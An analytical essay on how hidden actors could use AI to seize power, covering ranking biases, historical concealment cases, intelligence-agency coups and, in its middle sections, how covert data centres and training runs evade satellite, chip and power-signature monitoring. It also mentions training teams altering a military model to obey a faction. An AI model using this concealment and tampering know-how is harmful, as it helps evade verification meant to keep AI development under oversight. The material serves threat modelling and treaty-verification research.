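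If the explanation is ambiguity, people count a missing cause under a neighbouring branch because the categories have unclear edges. Someone who thinks of a faulty starter motor might count it under "battery". The categories in rankings of AI actors have very unclear edges. Banerjee's "senior officials in the United States" could include the head of an intelligence agency, and a faction of officers could count as "military officials". Some hidden actors who seem to be missing from the lists may therefore already be covered by a broader category, which would weaken the case that analysts underrate them.

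The figures for the car offer only a weak test, because the group had just 29 people. If people had mainly moved starter faults to the battery, the battery's share should have grown proportionally more than the others. It grew by almost exactly the same proportion, which fits forgetting or trust better than reclassification.

### Splitting the "others" line

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

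s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The theory also assumes that listing a possibility's parts separately never reduces its total support. "An insider, an intelligence agency or a covert faction" covers no more than "someone else" does, but naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the rest easier to keep in mind. The theory predicts that a possibility's judged probability will rise when it is split into parts and fall when its rivals are. The experiments confirmed both predictions.

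Suppose an analyst is asked who would be behind the first AI-enabled coup and, in this invented example, assigns support of 40 to company leaders, 30 to heads of state, 20 to military officers and 10 to all others. If the analyst then splits "all others" into intelligence agencies (8), insiders at AI companies (7), covert factions (5) and anyone else (5), the group's total rises from 10 to 25. If the analyst instead leaves "all others" whole and names five company leaders, giving each 12, the total for company leaders rises from 40 to 60.

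| Group | Nothing split | "All others" split | Company leaders split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | 40% | 35% | 50% |
| Heads of state | 30% | 26% | 25% |
| Military officers | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| All others | 10% | 22% | 8% |

The analyst has the same information in every column, yet splitting "all others" more than doubles its share and moves it from last place to third. The published rankings more often resemble the last column, because there are only a few leading companies and anyone can name the people who run them. Nobody can split a covert faction into its members without knowing who they are. Even an analyst with no particular interest in famous people can therefore underrate hidden actors. The theory doesn't determine which column is right, however, and an analyst who splits every group as finely as possible will still split the well-known ones more finely.

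Support theory also predicts that when people judge several possibilities one at a time, their answers will add up to more than 100%, because each possibility is named while its alternatives are lumped together. An analyst can check for this by separately estimating each actor's chance of being behind the first coup and adding up the results. If the total is 140%, the estimates for the named actors are too high overall, and one remedy is to set aside some probability for unlisted actors before naming anyone. Tversky and Koehler found that the excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies, such as how many cases out of 100, instead of probabilities. Using frequencies is probably only a partial remedy, since the question about the car was already about delays out of 100.

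These experiments concern names, deaths, cars and other ordinary judgements. There may be no experiment on people ranking actors who could seize power with AI, but one would be easy to run. Researchers could give half of a group of analysts a list with separate lines for intelligence agencies, insiders and covert factions, give the other half a list without those lines, and compare the percentages each half assigns to "all others". If analysts with the full list gave those three actors a total of 30%, analysts with the short list should put "all others" 30 points higher. A difference of only 5 points would mean that analysts make much the same error as people in the car experiment. A difference of nearly 30 would be good evidence that they don't, and that the published rankings put visible actors first for better reasons.

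### Vivid plots

The same habits can make people overrate hidden actors. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence, because it becomes easier to remember and imagine. Their example is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists in the field drew public attention to a remote risk that newly created organisms might escape and cause contamination. At first people praised the scientists for being responsible, but the scientists soon regretted raising the risk. Speculation grew, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many of those discussing the subject forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

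Slovic and colleagues also mention that a vivid film can seriously distort people's judgement of a risk. Rogue spies and moles are stock characters in thrillers, so some readers may find it easier to imagine a plot by an intelligence agency than one by a software executive. Availability would then lead them to overestimate the danger from agencies and still overlook the danger from, say, a group of procurement officials, who rarely appear in films. A writer who describes a secret plot in detail to make readers take such plots seriously may also encourage them to see central direction where there is none.

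In the example above, covert factions had 5 units of support out of 115, or about 4%. Suppose the analyst replaces that entry with four detailed plots and gives each one 3 units. Factions now have 12 out of 122, or about 10%, although the analyst has no new evidence. Adding detail to a plot should make it less likely. A faction that corrupts a military model through a particular contractor during a particular crisis can't be more probable than a faction that corrupts a military model in any way, but it is much easier to picture.

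## How actors hide their means and motives, and how much AI capability can be hidden

All these errors would happen even if nobody tried to mislead the analyst, but plotters will try. Denial means keeping true information from an observer, as when a company locks away its training logs. Deception means giving the observer false information or a false impression, as when the company edits the logs before handing them over.

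### Withholding and imitating signals

A group that wants to train its own AI model without anyone noticing needs chips, so sellers will have records of a large order. The chips need electricity, which a utility measures, and they give off heat, so the building needs cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. The group also needs engineers, whose friends and former colleagues may hear about the project. The group can withhold or disguise each of these signals, but doing so has drawbacks.

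| Signal | Denial | Deception | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | Buy small lots through several firms | Pose as an ordinary cloud business | Higher prices, slower delivery |
| Power and heat | Generate power on site, build underground | Pass the site off as a cryptocurrency mine | Harder construction and repairs |
| Staff | Hire few people and tell each one very little | Tell them the work is defensive | Fewer experts, more uncaught mistakes |
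| Requests for access | Use only permissions the group already has | Give productivity or security as the reason | Less reach, or a story to keep up |
| Talk of intentions | Write nothing down | Promise restraint in public | Trouble recruiting and coordinating |

Denial gets harder as a project grows, because there is more to hide. Deception is less affected by size, since a false explanation can cover a large building as easily as a small one. But the explanation has to be consistent with everything else observers can check. They would expect a site disguised as a cryptocurrency mine to earn cryptocurrency, for example, and one disguised as a vaccine factory to ship vaccines.

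Both methods lower d, the chance that a plot produces a sign the analyst sees. Plotters can also deceive without hiding anything, by raising f, the chance of a false alarm. In the earlier example, innocent agencies gave a sign only 2% of the time, so seeing one raised suspicion of a secret agency from 5% to 21%. If the plotters spread enough false rumours to make innocent agencies look suspicious 8% of the time, a genuine sign raises suspicion only to about 6%.

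Skill at hiding may also go with the ability to do harm, since both take patience, money, discipline and an understanding of how the other side thinks. In a hypothetical set of 100 plots, 80 are clumsy and 20 are skilful. Investigators catch 90% of the clumsy plots and 20% of the skilful ones. Of the plots they miss, 5% of the clumsy ones and 25% of the skilful ones succeed. Investigators therefore catch 72 clumsy plots and 4 skilful ones, so skilful plots make up about 5% of the cases available to study. But they account for 4 of the 4.4 expected successes, or about 91%. An analyst who studied only the captured plotters would therefore learn almost nothing about the dangerous ones.

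These numbers are based on the assumption that hiding does not make skilful plotters less likely to succeed, which is probably wrong. A group that recruits nobody new, buys nothing large and never tests its plan is hard to detect, but it is also less likely to succeed. Whether hiding helps a plot overall depends on how much of what the plot needs is hard to hide. The balance was quite different in two well-documented cases.

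### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. Between then and 1975, when the treaty took effect, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines, drugs and other microbiological products. It did make some of these, but it also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy director, wrote in the memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed about 30,000 people at its height.

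The Soviet government could not hide laboratories and factories for 30,000 people, so it hid their purpose. Fermenters that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, so the equipment did not prove that the work was military. Junior staff were told that it was civilian, and some people with higher clearance were told a second cover story, that it was for defence against other countries' biological weapons. Only a small number knew the whole purpose.

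Outsiders did get a sign of the weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory belonged to a separate part of the programme. The United States publicly suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and had case histories to support this. Some Western scientists found their explanation plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that plotted where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and in 1994 the team published its conclusion that the spores came from the laboratory.

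Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and said the programme was about ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, when Biopreparat had existed for about 18 years, and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account.

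Biopreparat is strong evidence that a big project can stay hidden. However, it had unusual help from the Soviet state, which controlled the press, the borders and the careers of everyone involved. An AI company in California controls none of these. But AI might remove the weakness that exposed Biopreparat, which was that its scientists could defect. Davidson and colleagues point out that someone with exclusive access to advanced AI could develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle.

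### India's 1998 nuclear tests

India had far less to hide, and had to hide it for only a few months. In December 1995 American satellites photographed activity at Pokhran, the test site in the Rajasthan desert where India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The American ambassador showed Indian officials one of the pictures, and no test followed. The officials also learned which signs the satellites could pick up.

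When a new Indian government decided to test nuclear weapons in 1998, army engineers at Pokhran worked mainly at night. They returned heavy vehicles to the same spots before morning, covered cables with sand and vegetation, and tracked when satellites would pass. Scientists arrived in small groups, in army uniforms and under false names. Some of the test shafts dated from the early 1980s, so the engineers had less digging to conceal. India set off three devices on 11 May and two on 13 May, and American intelligence gave no warning of the first tests.

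India's motive was public. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had just come to power, had said in its election manifesto that it would exercise the option to introduce nuclear weapons. Indian officials had since reassured American visitors, and the Americans trusted those reassurances more than the manifesto. That June, Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, told reporters that analysts and policymakers had assumed the new government would behave as they would have. Checklists for spotting deception tend to focus on what an opponent may be hiding, but the most useful evidence in this case was the published manifesto.

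Seismic stations around the world recorded the explosions on 11 May, but seismologists found no signal from the much smaller ones that India said it set off on 13 May. Outsiders couldn't confirm the second set with the instruments meant to detect them, even though they knew the place and date and India had admitted to the explosions.

India concealed only its timing, since anyone could have known it had the means and the motive. Biopreparat concealed its motive for well over a decade, though its buildings were in plain view. A chief executive planning a coup would be more like India, because their resources would be known and they would have only one decision to hide. A faction inside a military AI programme would be more like Biopreparat, because its work would look like everyone else's.

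### How often deception works

Anyone who collects cases of deception like these is likely to pick the ones that worked. This problem affects the best-known data on the subject, which come from Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969). *Stratagem* compared military operations from 1914 onwards and found that attackers who used deception surprised their opponents in the great majority of cases, much more often than attackers who didn't.

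Whaley took the operations from military histories, so they are not a random sample. Historians like to write about successful ruses and may leave out a feint that nobody noticed. Suppose that commanders try 100 deceptions and half achieve surprise. If historians record 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, a reader will find 45 successes and 15 failures and conclude that deception works 75% of the time. The bias could also run the other way, because the losers may never discover the best deceptions, but the winners of a war usually describe them afterwards.

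*Military Deception in Focus* examined 40 randomly chosen historical battles and found deception in 30% to 53% of military operations, whereas earlier estimates had been above 80%. The gap suggests that researchers' selection of cases has made deception look more common than it was. The study measured how often commanders used deception, so it doesn't show that Whaley's success rate is wrong.

Figures from war are also a poor guide to coups. An army at war expects its enemy to lie and can check for deception using scouts, prisoners and intercepted messages. The auditors of an AI company may expect honesty and see only what the company gives them, which would make them easier to deceive. But someone who builds AI systems for a coup might have to mislead colleagues for years, while a general needs to mislead the enemy for only a few weeks.

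### Could a secret data centre stay secret?

Biopreparat could share its equipment with a vaccine industry, but frontier AI may need so many chips, so much power and so many specialists that only a few well-known organisations can have it. If so, it would be right to rank hidden actors low. Researchers who study how to enforce international AI agreements have recently worked on nearly the same question, because an agreement to limit AI would achieve little if a country could keep a secret data centre.

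Researchers usually measure the size of an AI data centre in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. A data centre of that capacity needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It looks odd from above because it might cover only 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of smaller American commercial buildings have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

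Those results are for owners who aren't trying to hide. With active concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider 100,000 difficult to conceal. Labelling a data centre as a cryptocurrency mine could help hide it, because both use power at a steady rate. American cryptocurrency miners run at least 137 sites, some drawing up to 500 megawatts.

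Counting chips leaves a similar gap. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which is ten times as many as a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would need.

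Electricity is the harder problem for an actor hiding a large site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. It also notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors producing up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government could generate that much out of sight, though a private faction probably couldn't. But the paper reports that chips' computing performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for five years, the same computing power would need about 12 megawatts, close to the limit of what satellites can reliably detect.

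*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a seabed facility could support training runs on 100,000 H100-equivalents and might escape detection completely once it was working. Observers would be more likely to catch it during construction or maintenance, if they watched shipyards and cable-laying vessels, and AI training currently needs a lot of hands-on repair. Repairs would be much easier in mines and excavated caverns, and the owners could pass off the digging as civil engineering.

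An actor might instead train a forbidden model inside a known data centre. Training makes the power draw pulse as thousands of chips work and wait together, so an inspector with a power meter might recognise it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulated operators who disguise the pulse by varying the amount of work in each step. Its detection test examined short windows of power data and gave a false alarm in 1% of them. Against one disguise, the test detected slowly pulsing runs in almost every window and faster ones in 8% to 20% of windows. Since a frontier run lasts for weeks or months, even an 8% detection rate per window would expose it before long.

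Another disguise worked better. Runs within a certain range of speeds set off the test in only 1% to 7% of windows. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence never built up, so this test would not have caught them however long it ran. Listening for longer probably wouldn't have detected Flight 447's silent beacons either.

None of this research reveals much about what classified methods can do. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their limit of 10,000 rests on a single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. If agencies can, a government is much more likely to detect a secret data centre than a researcher writing a public threat ranking is. An agency that builds its own secret data centre would also know better than anyone what the search methods miss.

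### How much a hidden cluster could do

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, three famous AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. An analyst who watched just those three would have missed at least 70% of it, though much of that belongs to other large technology companies.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and large runs usually achieve around 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to carry out 10^26 operations, and 100,000 would take 29 days. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders generally overestimated the computing power involved, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*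 (2026). So a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which is near the limit of what satellites reliably detect, could in principle carry out a training run as large as those behind most Claude models of 2026 in under ten months.

Outsiders' errors had made frontier AI look harder to hide than it is. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figures very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A commenter added that covert projects now looked easier than people had assumed. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed, pointing out that the figure covered most of the year's models but not necessarily the strongest. Nesov guessed that reproducing Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations, even with the improved methods of 2026.

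Anthropic needed less computing power because it had better algorithms, which it hasn't published. A covert group with the same chips and ordinary methods would get a weaker model. It would also have to run experiments and go through failed training runs before a successful one, and the 290 days don't include these. A group that obtained the unpublished methods from someone inside a leading company could skip many of the experiments.

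After training a model, the plotters would also have to run it to carry out a coup. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a large company in 2030 would have AI equivalent to one million to ten billion workers. By the same method, 100,000 H100s would be equivalent to 1,000 to 10 million workers, which ranges from the size of a medium-sized company to a large workforce for any conspiracy. The large company in 2030 would still have a thousand times as many workers.

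### What visible companies keep private

Actors at the top of every list can also hide capability. Frontier companies use their newest models internally for some time before release, and release some late or never. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with charts that included three unreleased models from August, September and November. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

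Leaving out internal models changes how fast the whole field appears to be progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress had stayed the same, apart from one jump. Including the internal models makes the acceleration clear. Mowshowitz also notes that even Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who follows the subject professionally, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, whereas the estimate with internal models was about 1.9.

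*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is the fullest outside review of these internal data. Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, figures on computing use and interviews with staff, but kept the right to redact anything non-public. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. Anthropic let METR disclose that redactions had been made, and METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

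In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. Someone reading the public version would have had little chance of reaching that view on their own.

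Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for this secrecy, so analysts can infer little about intent from it, as with an agency's secret budget. But if a chief executive has a model several months ahead of anything public, analysts who judge by released products will underrate the company's capability, even though the company is one of the most visible actors in the world.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI does, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. The figures on computing power would be the most useful against a leader who diverts resources, but only if the categories are narrow. On Davidson and colleagues' figure, one per cent of the largest company's computing power in 2030 would equal about a million H100s, ten times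 the largest secret facility considered here. A broad category such as "research" could hide a diversion of that size.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on the subject. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

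SB 53 does not require a company to announce that an internal model exists, publish what it can do, or say who inside the company may use it. A company must publish a report on a model when it releases that model, and it may remove trade secrets from anything it publishes. The law also protects some employees who report serious dangers, which may matter more than the required reports if a company's leader lies to the state.

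McCandlish also warned, as IT之家 reported, that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic supported that threshold when it backed SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days, so the lower threshold would cover smaller projects, but only if someone knew about them.

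The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. But the Act mostly governs models that companies put on the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers a model that the developer never releases. The United States has no comparable federal law. A company leader can therefore comply with most of these rules while outside analysts know very little about the company's unusually strong internal model.

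### What an actor without a laboratory can get

A group that can't train its own model can download an open-weight one, whose developer has published the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run a copy in private, remove its safeguards and retrain it, and the original developer can't monitor what the copy does. Acquiring capability this way is nearly invisible, since thousands of people download the same files for ordinary reasons.

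How much capability such a group gives up depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. If the best open-weight model is three months behind the best public closed model, the group is even further behind a company's leaders, who can use unreleased models. Anthropic's unreleased August model was already more than three months old in December. If it was ahead of every public model, the group would be perhaps six months behind Anthropic's staff, and further behind anyone using the November model.

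Faster progress also makes each month of delay matter more. If the pace doubles, a six-month gap covers as much progress as a year did before.

The lag between the best company models and open-weight models isn't very reassuring if some fixed level of AI ability is enough for a coup. If the lag is six months, a model as good as January's best will be free to download by July, unless open-weight developers stop publishing. The lag is more reassuring if success depends on beating defenders who have their own AI, because a hidden group with an older model would face governments and companies with newer models and far more copies of them.

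A small group can therefore conceal its intentions, its membership, a good open-weight model and perhaps a few thousand chips. A state can conceal more, probably including a cluster of tens of thousands of chips. Nobody outside a leading AI company is likely to secretly build a model as good as the company's best, or to run as many copies. A hidden group also cannot raise its own army or get a military to install AI systems from an unknown supplier. It has to get these capabilities through a visible institution, by recruiting someone with access, stealing or tampering with a model, or already having a member who works there.

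This lends considerable support to the rival explanation for the rankings, since the people in charge of visible institutions don't need to borrow anyone else's resources. But it is a better reason to rank the institutions highly than to rank their leaders highly. A training team that alters a model before the armed forces buy it doesn't need a secret data centre. The company pays for the chips and the electricity bill looks normal, so the team only has to hide whom the model will obey.

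## Intelligence agencies as candidates for power

The published rankings don't list intelligence agencies as candidates for power, although agencies have secret budgets, legal permission to hide their work, and staff whose job is to deceive people. Perhaps many people think agencies are too badly run to be dangerous. Trevor (2023), in *Assessment of intelligence agency functionality is difficult yet important*, argues that agencies have this reputation because people listen to the wrong former employees.

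### The argument from turnover

Trevor, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues that outsiders underestimate intelligence agencies because they hear mainly from people who have worked in the worst departments. Corruption, incompetence and infighting drive staff away from these departments, and the high turnover produces more people who can describe them. Good management, interesting work and valuable secrets keep staff in the better departments, so outsiders hear less about those. They conclude that the whole agency is harmless. Trevor thinks agencies are more likely a mixture, with a few very capable groups whose influence is out of proportion to their size.

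Suppose an agency has a weak division and a strong one, each with 5,000 people. Each year 1,000 people (20%) leave the weak division and 250 (5%) leave the strong one, so 80% of the former employees an outsider could meet come from the weak division. If people from the strong division are also half as willing to talk, they supply only 11% of the accounts. This part of the argument is sound, and an outsider who knew the turnover rates could correct for them by giving more weight to accounts from the strong division.

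The claim that weak departments have higher turnover is much less certain, and Trevor offers no figures for it. Skilled people also leave because other employers want them. The Washington Post reported in January 2018 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, had lost several hundred hackers, engineers and data scientists since 2015, many of them to better-paid jobs. If the strong division has the higher turnover, outsiders overrate the agency by the same arithmetic.

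The public learns about intelligence agencies from leaks and films as well as from former employees. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked NSA documents that described some of the agency's most sophisticated work. Retired officers' memoirs and films may flatter the agencies. Nobody seems to have measured whether the public, on balance, overestimates or underestimates what agencies can do.

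Trevor adds that an agency could find it useful to look like a dull bureaucracy. That is true, and it makes apparent incompetence weaker evidence of real incompetence, but it is still evidence. Suppose an agency is equally likely to be capable or weak, and that a capable one looks incompetent half the time and a weak one 90% of the time. An analyst who sees apparent incompetence should lower the chance that the agency is capable from 50% to 36%.

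Even a very capable agency may have no wish to govern. Trevor worries mostly about abuses smaller than a coup, such as an agency's leader or a "corrupt clique" inside it going after people who stand in the way of a policy. Trevor expects these abuses to accumulate while a country keeps its elections and courts. The argument from turnover is therefore a reason to distrust low estimates of agencies' ability to take power, but it isn't evidence that they want to.

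### What readers objected to

In the most detailed reply on LessWrong, a commenter accepts that governments contain some extremely capable groups, such as those behind American spy satellites and the NSA's hacking programmes, which stayed secret until Snowden exposed them, shocking security engineers. But the commenter argues that any large organisation can concentrate on only one or two things at a time, and does remarkable work on those while everything else runs on routine. In 2023, governments did not seem to be concentrating on AI. The commenter had heard for years that a secret government AI project must be far ahead of the public ones, but had never seen one turn up.

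That objection was reasonable in 2023, but it depended on governments not having turned to AI yet. The commenter acknowledged that this could change, and warned that the situation would then be very different and that outsiders might not notice.

Another commenter accused Trevor of working out what technology might allow and then assuming agencies already had it. The commenter thought governments were unlikely to be ahead of the advertising industry at analysing and influencing large groups of people, because advertisers work on similar problems with more money and better staff. The CIA can break laws Google has to obey, but it can't operate openly abroad. Trevor replied that this belief would be very harmful if it were wrong and asked for more detail.

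The essay's weakest passage is about lie detection. Trevor predicts that working lie detectors would transform how organisations are run, because a manager could question every subordinate and break up any faction coordinating around a lie. This would matter a great deal to anyone planning a coup. But Trevor also calls it "unambiguously a mistake" to dismiss the technology as inaccurate, and rates its present reliability as closer to a toss-up. A reader on another forum where the essay appeared checked the paper Trevor cited and found that it advises courts to keep excluding brain scans as evidence of lying until the method meets scientific standards. The same reader quoted a 2016 review which explains that brain scans and older polygraph tests share a basic problem. Both can pick up emotional arousal or attention, which honest people have too.

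### Montesinos in Peru

The best-documented case of an intelligence chief who controlled a modern state is Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran much of Peru in the 1990s in the name of President Alberto Fujimori. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) reconstructed how Montesinos exercised control from his own receipts, contracts and videotapes.

The army expelled Montesinos on charges of selling secret documents to the United States, and he then worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. Fujimori, who won the presidency in 1990 with no political experience and no real party, made him an adviser and informal head of the national intelligence service, the SIN. Military officers held the official title of director for most of the decade, so an organisation chart would have shown Montesinos only as a presidential adviser.

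Peru had opposition parties, courts, elections and a free press, and Montesinos kept all of them running while he bribed the people in charge. The payments below date from 1998 to 2000, when his main aim was to get Fujimori a third term.

| Who was paid | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
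| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest | More than $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for 26 of those involved. Even so, television clearly took about 85% of the money. They attribute this to the number of people Montesinos needed. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve legislators to switch parties and five to stay in theirs and inform on their colleagues. With 69 opposition members to choose from, he could replace anyone who asked for too much. On the Supreme Court, he needed only three of the five judges. But any one popular channel could expose everything, so he had to buy all of them, and each owner could demand a high price.

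Under one channel's contract, Montesinos paid $500,000 a month for the right to review each day's news before broadcast. Baruch Ivcher, the channel's majority owner until 1997, later said he had refused $19 million for control of its news. After the channel reported on torture within the SIN and on Montesinos's income, the government stripped Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners couldn't own a television channel, and a friendly judge gave control to the minority shareholders.

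The SIN's budget was secret, and Congress did not supervise it. By 2000 it gave Montesinos about $1.1 million a month to spend as he liked, and other government agencies gave him another $750,000 in unrecorded cash. Together, these sums covered about half of the bribes in the table. The rest came from state contracts, arms deals and other illegal business, and his bookkeeper put the total flow at $8 million to $9 million a month. Even an analyst who had seen the SIN's secret accounts would have badly underestimated how much he could spend.

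Montesinos recorded his own crimes because he could not enforce corrupt bargains in court. He had bribe-takers sign receipts and had hidden cameras film them accepting the cash, so anyone who turned on him would be exposed too. The tapes also protected him from Fujimori, who could not dismiss him because Montesinos could use them to destroy him.

In September 2000 an opposition politician, Fernando Olivera, obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a legislator, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Nobody knows how it left Montesinos's office. Olivera played it at a press conference, and Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers, showed it repeatedly. Montesinos had never bought the station, which belonged to a newspaper whose owners valued their reputation highly. The other channels began to broadcast the tape too, despite Montesinos's threats. Fujimori fled to Japan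 and resigned by fax, and police arrested Montesinos in Venezuela. More than 1,400 Peruvians faced criminal charges.

Montesinos is good evidence that an analyst can name the right government and still misjudge who is running it. Anyone ranking threats to Peruvian democracy in 1999 would have put Fujimori first, and reasonably so, since he had closed Congress in 1992. The public already knew of Montesinos, whose tax returns Ivcher's channel had broadcast in 1997, and several newspapers kept criticising the government. He counts as a hidden actor because he concealed how much he could spend and how many people he controlled.

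Montesinos also depended on very many accomplices, any of whom might have betrayed him. Some of their work is now easy to automate. He had staff transcribing television around the clock to check that station owners were keeping their promises, and an AI system could do that without becoming a witness. It couldn't have replaced the judges and legislators, because he was paying for their legal authority, not their labour.

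### Security chiefs who took power or tried to

In South Korea, one intelligence chief killed the president in 1979, and another then took over the country. Kim Jae-gyu, director of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA), shot President Park Chung-hee at a dinner in October. Soldiers arrested Kim within hours. Chun Doo-hwan, a major general who ran a rival service, the army's Defense Security Command, led the investigation. On 12 December, Chun had the army's chief of staff arrested, and commanders allied with him brought troops into Seoul. He also took charge of the KCIA in April 1980 and became president that September.

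Vladimir Kryuchkov, chairman of the KGB, had more support at the start than Chun. In August 1991 he and the Soviet defence minister, interior minister and vice-president detained Mikhail Gorbachev at a holiday house in Crimea and declared a state of emergency. The plotters failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and officers of the KGB's own special forces balked at storming the building where he was holding out. The coup collapsed in three days.

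Other cases follow the same division. Manuel Noriega ran Panama's military intelligence for more than a decade but became the country's ruler only after taking command of its National Guard in 1983. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi had been Egypt's head of military intelligence, but by the time he removed the elected president in 2013 he was defence minister and commanded the armed forces. Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the Soviet security police when Stalin died in 1953, lasted less than four months before his colleagues had army officers arrest him. The successful ones commanded soldiers or had allies who did. (Yuri Andropov and Vladimir Putin both led security services before leading their countries, but the Communist Party chose the first and Yeltsin appointed the second as prime minister, so neither belongs on a list of coups.)

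Estimating how likely an intelligence chief is to seize power requires a count of all the chiefs who could have tried, so lengthening this list would not be enough. As a very rough estimate, suppose there were on average 140 countries between 1950 and 2010 and each replaced its intelligence chief every four years. About 2,100 people would have held the post. The rate would be about 0.5% if ten of them seized power and 1.4% if thirty did.

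Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's widely used 2011 list contains 457 coup attempts over the same period, about half of them successful. It is a good count of coups, but it doesn't count the intelligence chiefs who stayed loyal, and there may be no published research that does. Such a study would also have to decide who counts as an intelligence chief. Chun led a military counterintelligence service, and a researcher who classed him as a general would move one of the best-known cases from the intelligence group to the military one. A rate of 0.5% would be a reason to rank agencies low only if the rate for army commanders or heads of government was clearly higher.

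### Why agencies seldom rule

Most governments have several security services, and some keep them apart on purpose. Chun could investigate the KCIA because he ran a different service. The political scientist Erica De Bruin, using data on 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, found that coups were more likely to fail where rulers had set up forces outside the regular army to balance it. Rivalry between services can also hinder ordinary intelligence work. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) recounts that the failures before September 2001 led to changes in how American agencies shared information and to the creation of a Director of National Intelligence. Sharing more information probably makes the country safer from terrorists but slightly less protected from its own services.

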